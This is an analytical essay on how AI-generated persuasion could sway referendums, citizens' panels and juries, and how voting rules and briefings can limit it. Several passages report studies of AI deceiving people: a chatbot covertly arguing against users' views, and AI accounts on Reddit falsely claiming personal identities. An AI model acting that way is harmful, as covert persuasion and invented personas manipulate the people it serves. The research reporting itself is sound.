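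Most deliberators will first encounter AI through static text, such as a briefing or leaflet. Stanford University's *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* describes experiments in which people read AI-written arguments about policies such as a public smoking ban, a carbon tax or a ban on assault weapons. Their support typically moved 2 to 4 points on a 100-point scale, relative to that of people who read unrelated text, and messages written by ordinary people had about the same effect.

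The 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues gives a higher figure. Some participants only read a 200-word argument, and conversation moved people further than that by 2.9 points (41 percent) with one model and 3.6 points (52 percent) with another. This implies that the text alone moved people by about 7 points. The difference may be due to the issues, since the American ones included some on which people already held strong party views.

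All of these texts argued openly for a conclusion. The misleading audit summary from the invented city would look neutral, and readers may be less wary of it than of an argument. An official briefing is also much longer than 200 words. Both differences suggest the real effect could be larger than in the experiments, but nobody has measured it in this setting.

A model that only informs people seems much safer. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that conversations with a model instructed to argue for a side had a large and statistically clear effect. When the model only provided information, people did not move measurably towards its political leaning, and the result was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter. This is reassuring about the accidental slant of an ordinary model, but it doesn't cover cases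 where a proposer chooses what the model may mention.

### The gap between studies and the field

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, found almost no sign that AI changed results in the American midterms, as it should have if a few minutes with a chatbot can move opinion by 10 points. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90 percent of it on the Republican side, and the polls then underestimated Democrats by around four points in key races. One campaign tried chatbots for text-message canvassing, and 1.7 percent of the voters it contacted replied. Of those who replied, 10 to 20 percent stayed engaged for an hour or more, or about two or three of every thousand voters contacted. Foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT also found hardly any audience.

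The election results are weak evidence by themselves. Polls miss for many reasons, and a four-point error could easily hide a one-point AI effect in the other direction. Most of the money also went to advertisements, which never did best in experiments. The reply rates are more informative because they show that the influence was lost when nearly everyone ignored the chatbot.

The best field evidence comes from *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), an eight-week experiment that gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. One group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group had an unmodified chatbot, and a third had the unmodified chatbot followed by a single openly persuasive conversation. The covert chatbot moved opinion by 0.034 standard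 deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

The open conversation put the policy in front of everyone who had it, while the covert chatbot had to wait for its users to raise the subject, which people who mostly want recipes and help with emails rarely do. Because of this difference, the result doesn't show that covert persuasion is harmless or that openness makes an argument twenty times stronger. It is a good guide to what a slanted general-purpose chatbot might do to voters during a campaign, but not to what a panel chatbot might do when its users have come specifically to ask about the proposal.

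Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to change it. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of the comments. In more than two in five, the AI claimed a personal identity or background it did not have. Users awarded each account between 6 and 12 "deltas", the forum's mark for a changed mind. There was no control group, so the deltas can't be used to estimate an effect size, but they show that AI changed some minds outside a paid survey, among people who had come prepared to listen.

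### The argument from required attention

Political scientists have long divided persuasion into two steps: people have to receive a message, and then they have to accept it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, applied this distinction to AI. In its simplest form:

average shift = share of people who receive the message × shift among those who receive it

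With a reply rate of 1.7 percent and a shift of 13 points among those who reply, the average shift across all the voters contacted is about 0.2 points. This ignores any effect on people who read the first text but didn't reply. If 90 percent of a panel reads a one-sided briefing that moves its readers by 7 points, the average shift across the panel is 6.3 points, about thirty times as much, even though the briefing is the weaker form of persuasion.

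The gap between studies and the field is less reassuring for juries and citizens' panels than for referendums. Simon regards getting people's attention as the hard part of persuasion. It remains hard in a referendum, because voters can delete the text message and close the chatbot, but jurors have to sit through the evidence, and panel members have agreed to spend weekends on a single proposal, usually for payment. Tadepalli calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because participants sign up, give long, dense arguments their full attention and trust the source by default. Members of a citizens' panel generally do the same.

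The experiments still don't fully show how far AI could move panels and juries. Each participant in the main experiments heard only one advocate, talked to no other participants and answered within minutes. Jurors and panel members may hear from an opposing advocate, talk to one another and have days or weeks to think.

**Opposing arguments** probably make the biggest difference. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had models argue for or against conspiracy theories that their 3,996 American participants were unsure about. The models could raise belief as well as lower it, but a later correction reversed the rise. Instructing the models to use only accurate information also made them far less able to promote a conspiracy. However, correcting a false claim is easier than settling a disagreement about how many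 wrongful refusals are acceptable. A correction also has to reach the people who heard the original argument. A court guarantees this, whereas a panel's organisers have to arrange it and a referendum campaign cannot.

Even if both sides have equally good AI, their effects may not cancel out. The side with more true and relevant facts should gain, as one would want from deliberation. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that build the models can decide which positions the models will argue. If the best model refuses to help the city's opponents of automation, the contest is unequal even though everyone has access to it.

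**Group discussion** could weaken or strengthen the AI's influence. One member who has noticed the missing error rate can tell the other 59, while a lone participant in an experiment has no one to point it out. But if all 60 members read the same summary, they may arrive with the same bias and reinforce it in discussion. None of the controlled experiments above tested this.

Private use of a chatbot may also reduce how much disagreement reaches the group. In *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. A model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to another person and others to AI. Those who thought their partner was AI argued back less and were more persuaded. People in earlier pilot studies had described AI as having no real opinions or only fixed ones, so participants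 may have seen little point in trying to change its mind. The topics were trivial, and people might defend a view about welfare more vigorously. The contest with debaters would have missed any such effect because its participants did not know whether they were talking to AI. Knowing that a partner is AI does not necessarily protect people from its influence, but *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found that telling people it is biased against their party can weaken that influence.

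The effect shrinks over time but does not disappear. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36 to 42 percent of the shift from a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) reports that AI conversations reduced polarisation by 20 points in one experiment and that the effect persisted for a month, so shifts fade at different rates. The contest with debaters had the longest follow-up. Five to ten months later, among participants who answered again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4.

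If the benefits panel reads its briefing in the first week and votes in the sixth, a 7-point effect might shrink to about 3, unless members reread the briefing on the morning of the vote. A jury starts deliberating soon after the closing arguments, so the effect would have little time to fade. The decision can also outlast the opinions behind it. Ten months after a vote that AI helped to win, most of the persuasion may have worn off while the system is still deciding claims.

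Several days of study should also leave deliberators better informed, but this may help less than hoped. In the contest with debaters, the AI's lead over humans was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and still 5.4 points among those who knew more.

Because panel members have to pay attention, the experiments are a better guide to panels than election results are. When the opposing case is strong, they give an upper estimate of AI's influence. The experiments are a weaker guide to juries. Jurors also have to listen, but they hear spoken evidence from people whom opposing counsel can challenge, and that evidence concerns what happened rather than which policy is best. Jurors also did not volunteer, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people who would not choose to take part in conversations like those in the experiments may respond differently.

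### Who moves most

An average can hide a large effect on people who initially disagree. In the contest with debaters, 48 percent of those who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to the different human groups. The 2025 study's estimate for a maximally persuasive model is 15.9 points overall but 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. Some of that gap is arithmetic, since a person who starts at 90 has only ten points left to move, but a proposer still needs to win over opponents.

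Written messages may work differently from chatbots. The experiments Stanford describes found larger effects among Democrats and people who were already somewhat favourable. A briefing might therefore strengthen hesitant supporters' views, while a chatbot that can answer objections might persuade opponents.

Education and political views offer little protection against AI persuasion. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was statistically clear in 45 of the 49 demographic, political and psychological groups studied. A panel balanced by age, sex, region and education will represent the city better, but there is no reason to expect it to be much harder to persuade.

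### Plausible effects for each form of checkpoint

The ranges below are estimates that extrapolate from the experiments to situations nobody has tested. They show the average movement towards the side that AI favours, in percentage points of the vote.

| Situation | Compared with | Estimated shift |
|---|---|---|
| **Referendum:** AI campaigning or a slight slant in everyday chatbots, across all voters | The same campaign without AI | 0–2 |
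| **Referendum:** only those voters who have a long conversation with a persuasive chatbot | No conversation | 5–20 |
| **Sortition panel:** a one-sided briefing and no organised opposition | A balanced briefing | 2–7 |
| **Sortition panel:** a one-sided chatbot that every member uses, with no organised opposition | No chatbot | 8–15 |
| **Sortition panel:** either of these, with an equally strong opposing case and several weeks of discussion | Balanced material | 0–4 |
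| **Trial jury:** AI-drafted argument, delivered by a lawyer and answered by opposing counsel | The lawyer's own draft | 0–3 |
| **Trial jury:** one juror who privately consults a chatbot that takes a side | The evidence in court alone | 5–15 for that juror |

The low figure for referendums depends almost entirely on how many voters chatbots reach. If a tenth of voters had a serious conversation with a chatbot that moved them by 15 points, the national result would shift by 1.5 points, enough to decide a close vote. If half of all voters relied on a chatbot to explain the ballot question, and it consistently leaned to one side, the top of the range would be far too low.

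The jury estimates are the least certain because they are based on experiments about policy. The range for AI-drafted argument is low because of the human-speed result and the finding that AI-written text was about as persuasive as text by laypeople. Jurors would hear the lawyer argue the case anyway, so the estimate includes only how much AI improves the argument.

On a panel of 60, a shift of 2 to 7 points is about one to four votes, so a one-sided briefing would probably fall just short of the five votes needed to change the result in the invented city. A one-sided chatbot that all the members used could move five to nine votes.

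## Choosing the body and the voting rule

Whether a few extra votes change a decision depends on how many people are deciding and how many must agree. Suppose a persuasive message raises public support for a proposal from 45 to 55 percent. In a referendum with a simple majority, the message turns a defeat into a win. A panel of 100 people chosen by lottery is less predictable, because its share of supporters may differ from the public's. If each member votes yes independently, with a probability equal to the public's support, the chance of at least 51 yes votes rises from about 13 to 82 percent. Under a two-thirds rule, which requires 67 votes, the chance of passing rises from almost zero to about 1 percent.

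The two-thirds rule looks like a strong defence here, but only because support starts so far below two thirds.

| Chance that each person votes yes | Referendum, simple majority | Panel of 100, simple majority | Panel of 100, two thirds | Jury of 12, unanimous first ballot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Fails | 13% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| 55% | Passes | 82% | 1% | Under 1% |
| 60% | Passes | 97% | 9% | Under 1% |
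| 70% | Passes | Over 99% | 78% | 1% |
| 80% | Passes | Over 99% | Over 99% | 7% |
| 90% | Passes | Over 99% | Over 99% | 28% |

If the same ten-point shift takes support from 60 to 70 percent, it makes little difference under a simple majority but raises the chance of reaching two thirds from 9 to 78 percent. Persuasion can decide some proposals under any threshold, and raising the threshold changes which ones. Organisers should therefore estimate how much support the proposal would have if people saw balanced material before they choose a threshold.

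The panel in the invented city needs 40 votes out of 60 to approve the benefits system. If 60 percent of residents would support the system after reading balanced material, the panel has about an 18 percent chance of approving it. A one-sided briefing that adds seven percentage points of support raises that chance to 58 percent. The briefing would not have changed the outcome of a 44 to 16 vote, but nobody knows the margin when the briefing is sent out.

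Unanimity is the strictest voting rule. If each of 12 jurors independently has a 0.8 chance of voting guilty on the first ballot, all 12 will do so about 7 percent of the time. If each has a 0.9 chance, the figure is 28 percent. But jurors who disagree on the first ballot keep deliberating, so these figures are a poor guide to final verdicts.

### How jury majorities win over holdouts

In the 1950s Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel interviewed jurors from 225 trials and reconstructed their first ballots. The verdict most jurors favoured on that ballot became the final verdict more than 90 percent of the time, according to *Jury Decision Making* (Devine, Clayton and colleagues, 2001), a review of 206 studies. Kalven and Zeisel inferred that deliberation mattered little.

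A larger survey, of nearly 3,500 jurors in four American jurisdictions in 2000 and 2001, suggests that deliberation matters more. Waters and Hans (2009) report in *A Jury of One* that when at least 8 of 12 jurors agreed on the first vote, the majority still prevailed nearly nine times in ten. But Hans, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues found in *The Hung Jury* that juries acquitted in 11 of the 89 trials that began with a strong majority for conviction, and convicted in 3 of the 71 that began with a strong majority for acquittal. About four in ten jurors also said their first vote came in the middle of deliberations or later, so some persuasion had already happened by then.

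In practice, a unanimity rule works much like a two-thirds rule in which a strong first-ballot majority has a one-in-ten chance of losing. When each juror's chance of voting guilty rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the chance of at least eight guilty votes on the first ballot rises from 93 percent to nearly 100. If strong majorities prevail at the same rate either way, the chance of a conviction rises by only a few percentage points. The same shift matters more in a closer case, where a rise from 0.6 to 0.7 increases the chance of a strong majority for conviction from 44 percent to 72. This fits a pattern that Devine and colleagues describe, in which improper influences such as pretrial publicity have the most effect when the evidence is of middling strength.

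Jurors who give way have not always changed their minds. Depending on the measure, 38 to 54 percent of the juries that Waters and Hans studied included at least one juror who would have reached a different verdict alone. Of the dissenters who privately favoured acquittal, 35 percent held out and hung the jury, compared with 12.5 percent of those who privately favoured conviction. Kalven and Zeisel thought that jurors who held out to the end usually needed allies at the start. If that is right, a misleading source that persuades two of a jury's three dissenters may also lead the third to give way, even if unconvinced.

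The unanimity rule has some value even if most dissenters give way. Hans and colleagues note that juries assess the evidence less thoroughly when a majority is enough, because they can stop once they have the votes. In *Revisiting the Unanimity Requirement* (2005), Diamond, Rose and Murphy used recordings of real civil juries to question the trend towards dropping the rule.

### Condorcet's theorem and shared sources

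The classic argument for letting many people decide comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, who published his jury theorem in 1785. It concerns a choice between two options, one of which is correct. If each of n voters (an odd number, to avoid ties) independently has the same chance p of being right, then:

chance that the majority is right = sum of C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ over every k greater than n/2

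Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k voters are right. When p is above one half, the probability that the majority is right rises with n and approaches 1. In *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) calculate that 100,000 voters who are each right only 51 percent of the time would almost never be wrong as a group. They see this as a reason to distrust the theorem's assumptions.

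The weakest assumption is independence. A secret ballot stops voters from copying one another's votes, but their errors can still be correlated if they have relied on the same evidence. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine a government that asks economists in late 2007 whether a recession is coming. The economists never communicate, but if they all use the same misleading figures on the banks' health, most will make the same mistake. Krishna Ladha showed in the 1990s that shared information typically produces correlated votes, and proved versions of the theorem that allow for some correlation.

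For example, suppose 101 panel members read the same briefing, which is sound 80 percent of the time. Each member is right with probability 0.7 if the briefing is sound and 0.4 if it misleads, which averages to 64 percent. If each member were independently right 64 percent of the time, the majority would be right more than 99 percent of the time. With the shared briefing, the majority is almost always right when the briefing is sound but right only about 2 percent of the time when it misleads, or about 80 percent of the time overall. Adding members doesn't help, and a panel of 25 would do slightly better, at 82 percent, because a smaller panel is more likely to reach the right answer by chance when the briefing misleads.

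The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out the general result that a very large group is only as reliable as the facts its members share. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) likewise finds little benefit in adding voters when their votes are highly correlated. But even a low correlation can limit the benefit. In the example, the correlation between any two members is only about 0.06, which would be very hard to notice by comparing members in pairs.

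A chatbot can do similar damage even if only some members trust it. In one classic model, each voter copies the judgement of an "opinion leader" with probability c, and voters who don't copy are right with probability p. When the leader is wrong, a voter is right with probability (1 − c) × p. The majority of a large group goes wrong once this falls below one half, that is, when c is greater than 1 − 1/(2p). If members would be right 64 percent of the time by themselves, the majority goes wrong once more than about 22 percent of them copy a mistaken chatbot.

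Shared sources also make the size of a majority harder to interpret. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) consider someone who asks several AI systems the same question. A unanimous answer looks the same whether the systems are all right or all wrong, and correlated errors can make unanimous mistakes more common than they would be if the systems erred independently. They cite experiments in which people treated correlated signals as independent.

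In the briefing example, a vote of 61 to 40 would be overwhelming evidence that the majority was right if members erred independently. Because they share a briefing, a majority of that size is right only about a third of the time. A misleading briefing typically produces about 61 votes for the wrong side, and a sound one about 71 for the right side, so a majority of 71 to 30 is right about 98 percent of the time.

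Discussion among members is still worth allowing because it gives each of them more sources, even though it makes their votes more alike. Dietrich and Spiekermann think their revised theorem makes deliberation and education more important, since a large group cannot be relied on to get the answer right without them.

The theorem also applies only to questions with a right answer, such as whether the benefits system will wrongly refuse fewer people than caseworkers do. How many wrongful refusals the city should accept is a question of values, and the "right" vote on it may only mean the vote a member would cast if she understood the facts.

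### Requiring two panels to agree

If the main danger is a bad briefing, the city could convene two panels, give them briefings from separate sources and require both to approve. The table uses the same assumptions as the example above, with 101 members on each panel and briefings that fail independently. Here, a proposal is good if members ought to approve it and bad if they ought to refuse it.

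| Rule | Bad proposals that pass | Good proposals that pass |
|---|---|---|
| One panel, simple majority | 20% | 80% |
| One panel, two thirds | 2% | 61% |
| Two panels, a simple majority on each | 4% | 65% |
| Three panels, with a simple majority on at least two | 10% | 90% |

A two-thirds rule on a single panel seems to do as well as two panels at half the cost, but only because the misleading briefing in the example is less convincing than a sound one. If both briefings convinced 70 percent of members, the two-thirds rule would let through 15 percent of bad proposals, while two panels would still let through only 4 percent. AI may well be able to make a misleading briefing that convincing, so the second briefing is the safer protection.

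The city could instead split its 60 residents into two groups of 30 and require at least 16 votes in each. About 3 percent of bad proposals and 65 percent of good ones would then pass. Each group would be less representative than the full panel, but the city would not have to pay to recruit more people.

The benefit depends on the briefings being independent. Two teams that use the same language model to summarise the same audit may leave out the same figure. If a fault in one briefing meant a 50 percent chance of a fault in the other, both panels would be misled 10 percent of the time. Using different authors and models would help, and at least one team should examine the underlying data rather than the department's account of it.

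The table also assumes that briefings err against good proposals as often as in favour of bad ones. If the department supplies the material, most errors will probably favour a yes vote. A second panel would then barely reduce a good proposal's chance of passing, because even a misleading briefing would usually help it.

### When refusing does harm

A high threshold favours whoever is content with what happens if the vote fails. In criminal trials, a unanimity rule looks neutral but can help the prosecution. In *Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020), the US Supreme Court held that the constitution requires a unanimous jury to convict. It did not require unanimity to acquit, but Povilonis (2026), in *Nonunanimous Acquittals*, points out that 49 states do. Only Oregon treats a vote of 10 to 2 for acquittal as final. In the other states, if 11 jurors vote to acquit and one to convict, the jury hangs, and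 the government can try the defendant again. Mississippi tried Curtis Flowers six times for the same crime, and he spent two decades in prison although no conviction survived.

Letting a majority outvote holdouts, whether to convict or to acquit, would also favour one side. In 1972, Hans and colleagues recount, Justice William Douglas used Kalven and Zeisel's data to calculate the effect of Louisiana's nine-of-12 rule. Because the majority on a deadlocked jury usually favours conviction, the rule gave the prosecution about 44 extra wins for every 12 it lost. Oregon's present rule, which requires unanimity to convict but only ten votes to acquit, protects defendants the most.

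The case for a high threshold is strong in a criminal trial because a failed prosecution leaves the accused free. In the invented city, however, the two-thirds rule lets 21 residents block the new system and leave claims with caseworkers, who wrongly refuse four more claims in every 100 than the system would. If the city handles 10,000 claims a year, that means about 400 more wrongful refusals annually, although people with irregular earnings may be better off under the caseworkers.

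Opponents can use AI too, and a high threshold makes it easier for them to block a proposal. On the 100-person panel, a campaign that lowers support from 70 to 60 percent cuts the chance of reaching two thirds from 78 percent to 9 percent. A threshold that protects residents from the department's chatbot may therefore make them more vulnerable to a chatbot from a company that profits from the existing arrangement.

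Whether a second panel is worthwhile depends on the same balance of harms. In the table, adding one blocks about 16 more of every 100 bad proposals and about 16 more of every 100 good ones. If good and bad proposals are equally common, the city gains only if a wrongful approval does more harm than a wrongful refusal. That is plausible for a system that would be hard to remove, but less so for one the city could switch off in a week.

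Organisers can also reduce the harm of wrongly rejecting a proposal without making permanent approval easier. For example, a simple majority could authorise a six-month trial in which a caseworker reviews every refusal. Anything permanent would still need a two-thirds majority. The ordinance should end the trial automatically, because otherwise the department could keep extending it and never have to meet the higher threshold.

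### Juries, referendums and panels compared

| | Trial jury | Referendum | Sortition panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where persuasion matters most | Evenly balanced evidence | Support close to 50 percent | Support close to the threshold |
| What a misleading shared source can do | Leave a lone doubter without allies | Decide the vote if enough people rely on it | Mislead nearly everyone at once |
| Main protection available | Opposing counsel, and unanimity to convict | Many competing sources | Separate groups with separate briefings |
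| Main cost of a high threshold | Retrials, if acquittal also requires unanimity | A minority can keep a harmful law in place | A minority can block a useful change |

Juries work best for questions about what one person did, where both sides can test the evidence and a wrongful yes is much worse than a wrongful no. They would be a poor model for the benefits decision because twelve people are too few to represent a city, and a unanimity rule would give each of them a veto over everyone else's payments.

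A referendum gives every resident a say, and it is hard to mislead the electorate through any single briefing. But if many voters rely on the same chatbot, a referendum has no chance of correcting the chatbot's errors by drawing unusually many sceptics, as a small jury might. A very large panel has the same weakness. *Addressing the Limitations of Election and Sortition With Jury-Based Deliberative Democracy* favours large juries because they reduce random variation, but with 1,000 members and a simple majority, a shift in support from 45 to 55 percent raises the chance of a yes from under 1 percent to over 99 percent, almost as in a referendum.

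A panel is usually the better choice for a technical proposal with a measurable risk to a minority, because panel members have time to study and organisers can control how they are briefed. Once the panel is large enough to be a fair cross-section of the city, a second, independent briefing is usually a better use of money than more members.

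## Preparing the material that deliberators are given

Panel members may change their minds mostly before they begin to argue. In *When Does Deliberation Begin?* (2003), the political theorists Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer followed an Australian citizens' jury considering the future of a road through a rainforest. The jurors' views shifted more while they read, visited the site and heard witnesses than in the formal discussion afterwards. This was one small group, but the result suggests that organisers should take at least as much care over the briefing as over the meetings.

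Producing a briefing involves framing the question, choosing sources and witnesses, drafting, balancing, checking and publishing. AI can speed up every step, but each step has its own typical fault.

### Framing the question

Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, recall an old complaint about opinion polls, that people must answer a question someone else framed and their answers then pass for public opinion. The political scientist James Fishkin devised Deliberative Polling as a remedy. It surveys a random sample of people before and after they study and discuss an issue. As Revel and Pénigaud point out, it still confines people to options set in advance, and a panel with a veto usually has only two options.

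AI is most useful here for finding missing options. A model can list a dozen variants of the department's plan in a minute, and officials can then explain in public why they ruled each one out. But the department could also use the model to search for the most flattering wording. Organisers can detect this by giving two accurate wordings to similar groups and seeing whether the answers differ widely. Britain's Electoral Commission tests referendum questions with members of the public. In 2015 it warned that asking whether the country should "remain a member" of the European Union, yes or no, was unbalanced because the question named only one outcome. Parliament changed it to a choice between remaining and leaving.

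### Choosing sources and witnesses

A model can search thousands of studies, court decisions and complaints in an afternoon, but what it finds depends on who publishes the most. If the vendor of the benefits system has published ten technical reports and a legal-aid charity has published one, an AI summary of the evidence will probably reflect the vendor's view. Listing who paid for each source makes this imbalance quick to spot. Organisers should also ask which affected groups are represented by neither a document nor a witness.

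The OECD's 2020 good-practice principles, which DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide* builds on, call for a wide range of evidence and let members question speakers, including some they have chosen themselves. They also call for the team that runs a panel to work at arm's length from the authority that commissioned it. In Deliberative Polling, an advisory committee drawn from opposing sides reviews the briefing before participants see it. Such a committee is good at catching slant because someone on it has a reason to object, but it is less likely to notice when the briefing omits facts that embarrass both sides. It can also represent only the sides that the organisers thought to invite.

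Panels depend on their organisers more than their members may realise. *Reflections from the Chair* (Ni Shuilleabhain, 2026) describes how Ireland's Citizens' Assembly on Biodiversity Loss was run. Its 99 members met between May 2022 and January 2023. The government set the topic. The prime minister nominates the chair of an Irish assembly, and his department handled the funding and coordination, with civil servants on loan as the secretariat. Ni Shuilleabhain considers the assembly independent because the parliament that commissioned it stepped back from its decisions, and the assembly streamed every session live.

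That may be enough for an advisory body, since a government is entitled to choose what it wants advice about. But if the panel can veto a proposal, the same arrangement would put the proposer's own staff in charge of finding evidence against it. AI could make panels less dependent on the department, because a secretariat of three with a good model can do research it once had to request. However, the department can also use AI, and could send the secretariat 400 polished pages the week before the first meeting, leaving little time to check them.

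### Drafting and balancing

Organisers will probably use AI first for summaries, and AI summaries tend to overstate findings. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. They report that the models often turned a finding about the patients in one study into a claim about patients in general. The models' summaries were nearly five times as likely as human ones to contain such broad claims, and asking for accuracy did not solve the problem. In the invented city, a similar overstatement would be "the system makes fewer mistakes than caseworkers", which may be false for people with irregular earnings.

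Slant can also be too small to see in any single document. Sam Rickman, a researcher at the London School of Economics, took real care notes on 617 people from a London council, changed only the person's gender, and had several models summarise both versions. Google's Gemma described the men's health problems more bluntly and used words such as "disabled" and "complex" more often for them, while Meta's Llama 3 showed no clear difference. A council that used Gemma's summaries to decide who needed care might have given women less. The difference appeared only when Rickman compared thousands of pairs of summaries. Organisers can run a similar test by having a model summarise the same audit twice, once with the results for two groups swapped.

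Political slant is easier to reduce. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) asked about 10,000 Americans to judge how 24 models answered political questions. People of both parties tended to see the answers as leaning left, but they saw less slant when the researchers had told the models to be neutral. The study measured perceived slant, and a text can seem neutral even when it leaves out the most important fact.

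Human editing helps less than one might expect if editors start from a model's draft. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people write about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that the researchers had set to favour one answer. These participants were more likely to argue for that answer, and their own opinions in a later survey were closer to it. An official who edits a model's draft may be influenced in the same way.

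Balance also requires more than equal space. Giving a weak objection the same half-page as a strong one makes them look equally strong, and a model told to be balanced will readily do this. In Oregon, two supporters and two opponents of a ballot measure choose a fifth person, and the five together write a neutral explanation of it in no more than 500 words. The word limit matters as much as who the writers are, because much of AI's advantage over human persuaders disappeared when researchers made it write at human length and speed.

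### Checking and publishing

AI is good at checking what a briefing contains. It can trace each sentence to a page in the source, redo the arithmetic and flag any number that lacks a date. Omissions are harder to catch because nothing in the draft shows that a fact is missing. The most reliable check is to have someone read the source before any draft exists and list the facts that a fair opponent would insist on including. A second model can also do this, but it may miss the same facts as the first if both come from the same family.

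Organisers should then publish the material early enough for people to object. California puts its draft voter guide on public display for 20 days, during which any voter can ask a court to correct false or misleading text. For AI-written political content, *The AI Democracy Dilemma* proposes compulsory watermarks and independent audits, though it acknowledges that newer models can already erase such marks. A label would show only that a machine wrote the text, so a fuller record would help more. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, wants government agencies to keep a dossier on each AI system they use, covering its purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. Both the benefits system and the model that drafts the briefing about it need such a dossier.

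### The Swiss vote on taxing married couples

A Swiss court's decision in 2019 shows how much harm an unchecked number can do, even without AI. Married couples in Switzerland pay tax jointly, so a second income can push them into a higher band than they would face if unmarried. The Christian Democrats collected signatures for a constitutional amendment to end this "marriage penalty". Burger and Schaub (2019), in *«Ohrfeige» für den Bundesrat*, recount that the government at first favoured the amendment. Parliament recommended rejecting it, largely because the text also defined marriage as a union of a man and a woman. The law then barred the government from campaigning for a yes.

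The official booklet for voters said that about 80,000 two-earner couples, plus some pensioners, paid more tax because they were married. On 28 February 2016 the amendment failed by 1,664,224 votes to 1,609,152, according to a Swiss Federal Supreme Court judgment (2020). Most cantons voted yes, but the amendment also needed a majority of the popular vote. It would have passed if 27,537 people, fewer than one voter in a hundred, had voted yes instead of no.

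In June 2018 the government admitted that the true figure was about 454,000 couples. The tax authority had counted only couples without children, as The Local's *Tax penalty for married couples* (2018) explains. Another 324,000 couples paid less tax because they were married. The Christian Democrats went to court, and on 10 April 2019 the judges annulled the result. Swissinfo reported that this was the first time the court had annulled a nationwide vote.

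The judges objected both to the wrong total and to how officials had presented it. Burger and Schaub explain that officials had repeatedly quoted the figure without disclosing that it was an estimate or that it dated from 2001. Readers of the booklet therefore had no way to tell that the figure was a fifteen-year-old estimate rather than a count. According to the newspaper *Neue Zürcher Zeitung*, the administration had even produced a new estimate of 140,000 before the vote but withheld it to avoid unsettling people.

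The court could annul the vote without proof that the error had changed the result, because the margin was narrow, the fault was serious and a different outcome was possible. The figure may not have decided the vote. According to a survey taken afterwards, the amendment would probably have passed without its definition of marriage, which had attracted more media attention than the tax. The judges also noted that the no vote had left the law unchanged, so annulling it would cause little disruption. The court had earlier refused opponents' request for a new vote on a corporate tax reform passed in 2008, for the sake of legal certainty.

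That difference should worry anyone who relies on courts to correct the effects of a bad briefing. A no vote based on misleading material is fairly easy to undo, but a yes vote is harder to reverse because people come to depend on its results. If the invented city's panel approved the benefits system because of a false figure and the truth came out three years later, the caseworkers would be gone and a judge might well leave the system running.

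The Swiss remedy was also slow. The amendment's sponsors withdrew it in February 2020 and the court allowed this in October, so the second vote never took place (Swiss Federal Supreme Court, *Initiative « Pour le couple et la famille »*, 2020). Voters ended joint taxation only in March 2026, when 54 percent backed taxing spouses individually (Swissinfo, 2026). In 2019 the government had promised to work on procedures for correcting errors and for handling figures that change while parliament debates, according to Kennedy's *Swiss court overturns result of 2016 marriage tax referendum over misleading claims* (2019). It also commissioned a review of the tax authority's estimating model, including its assumptions.

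An AI checker with access to the tax records might have caught the problem, since a count that leaves out parents is an obvious thing to question. With only the tax authority's memo, it would have repeated the figure of "about 80,000".

### Official information for referendums

Ireland tries to keep the government from using its position to sway referendums. In November 1995, a week before a referendum on legalising divorce, the Irish Supreme Court ruled in the *McKenna* case that the government could not spend public money on promoting a yes vote. Ireland set up an independent Referendum Commission in 1998, which at first had to set out the arguments on both sides. After parliament dropped that duty in 2001, the commission only explained the proposal and encouraged people to vote. A permanent Electoral Commission took over this work in 2023.

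The spending rule has affected official conduct. In 2012 the court found that a government booklet and website about a children's rights amendment were not neutral, two days before people voted on it. Yet Irish judges have never annulled a referendum. They let the divorce result stand, although the amendment passed by only about 9,000 votes. Under a 2015 ruling, a challenger has to show a reasonable possibility that the wrongdoing affected the result, and that possibility must be serious enough that a reasonable person would no longer trust the result. The spending rule may become less effective as AI makes campaign material nearly free, since a ministry that spends almost nothing can still publish something one-sided. Courts would then have to examine the content, as they did in 2012.

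California and several other American states send voters a guide in which each side argues its case. California's guide also includes each side's rebuttal and a non-partisan analyst's explanation of the measure and its cost. One benefit is that voters learn who supports and who opposes a measure. For *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias* (1994), Arthur Lupia surveyed Californians who had just voted on five competing car insurance measures. Those who knew little about the measures but knew what the insurance industry wanted voted much like the best-informed voters. A well-written AI summary that left out the backers' names would have removed the information most useful to these voters.

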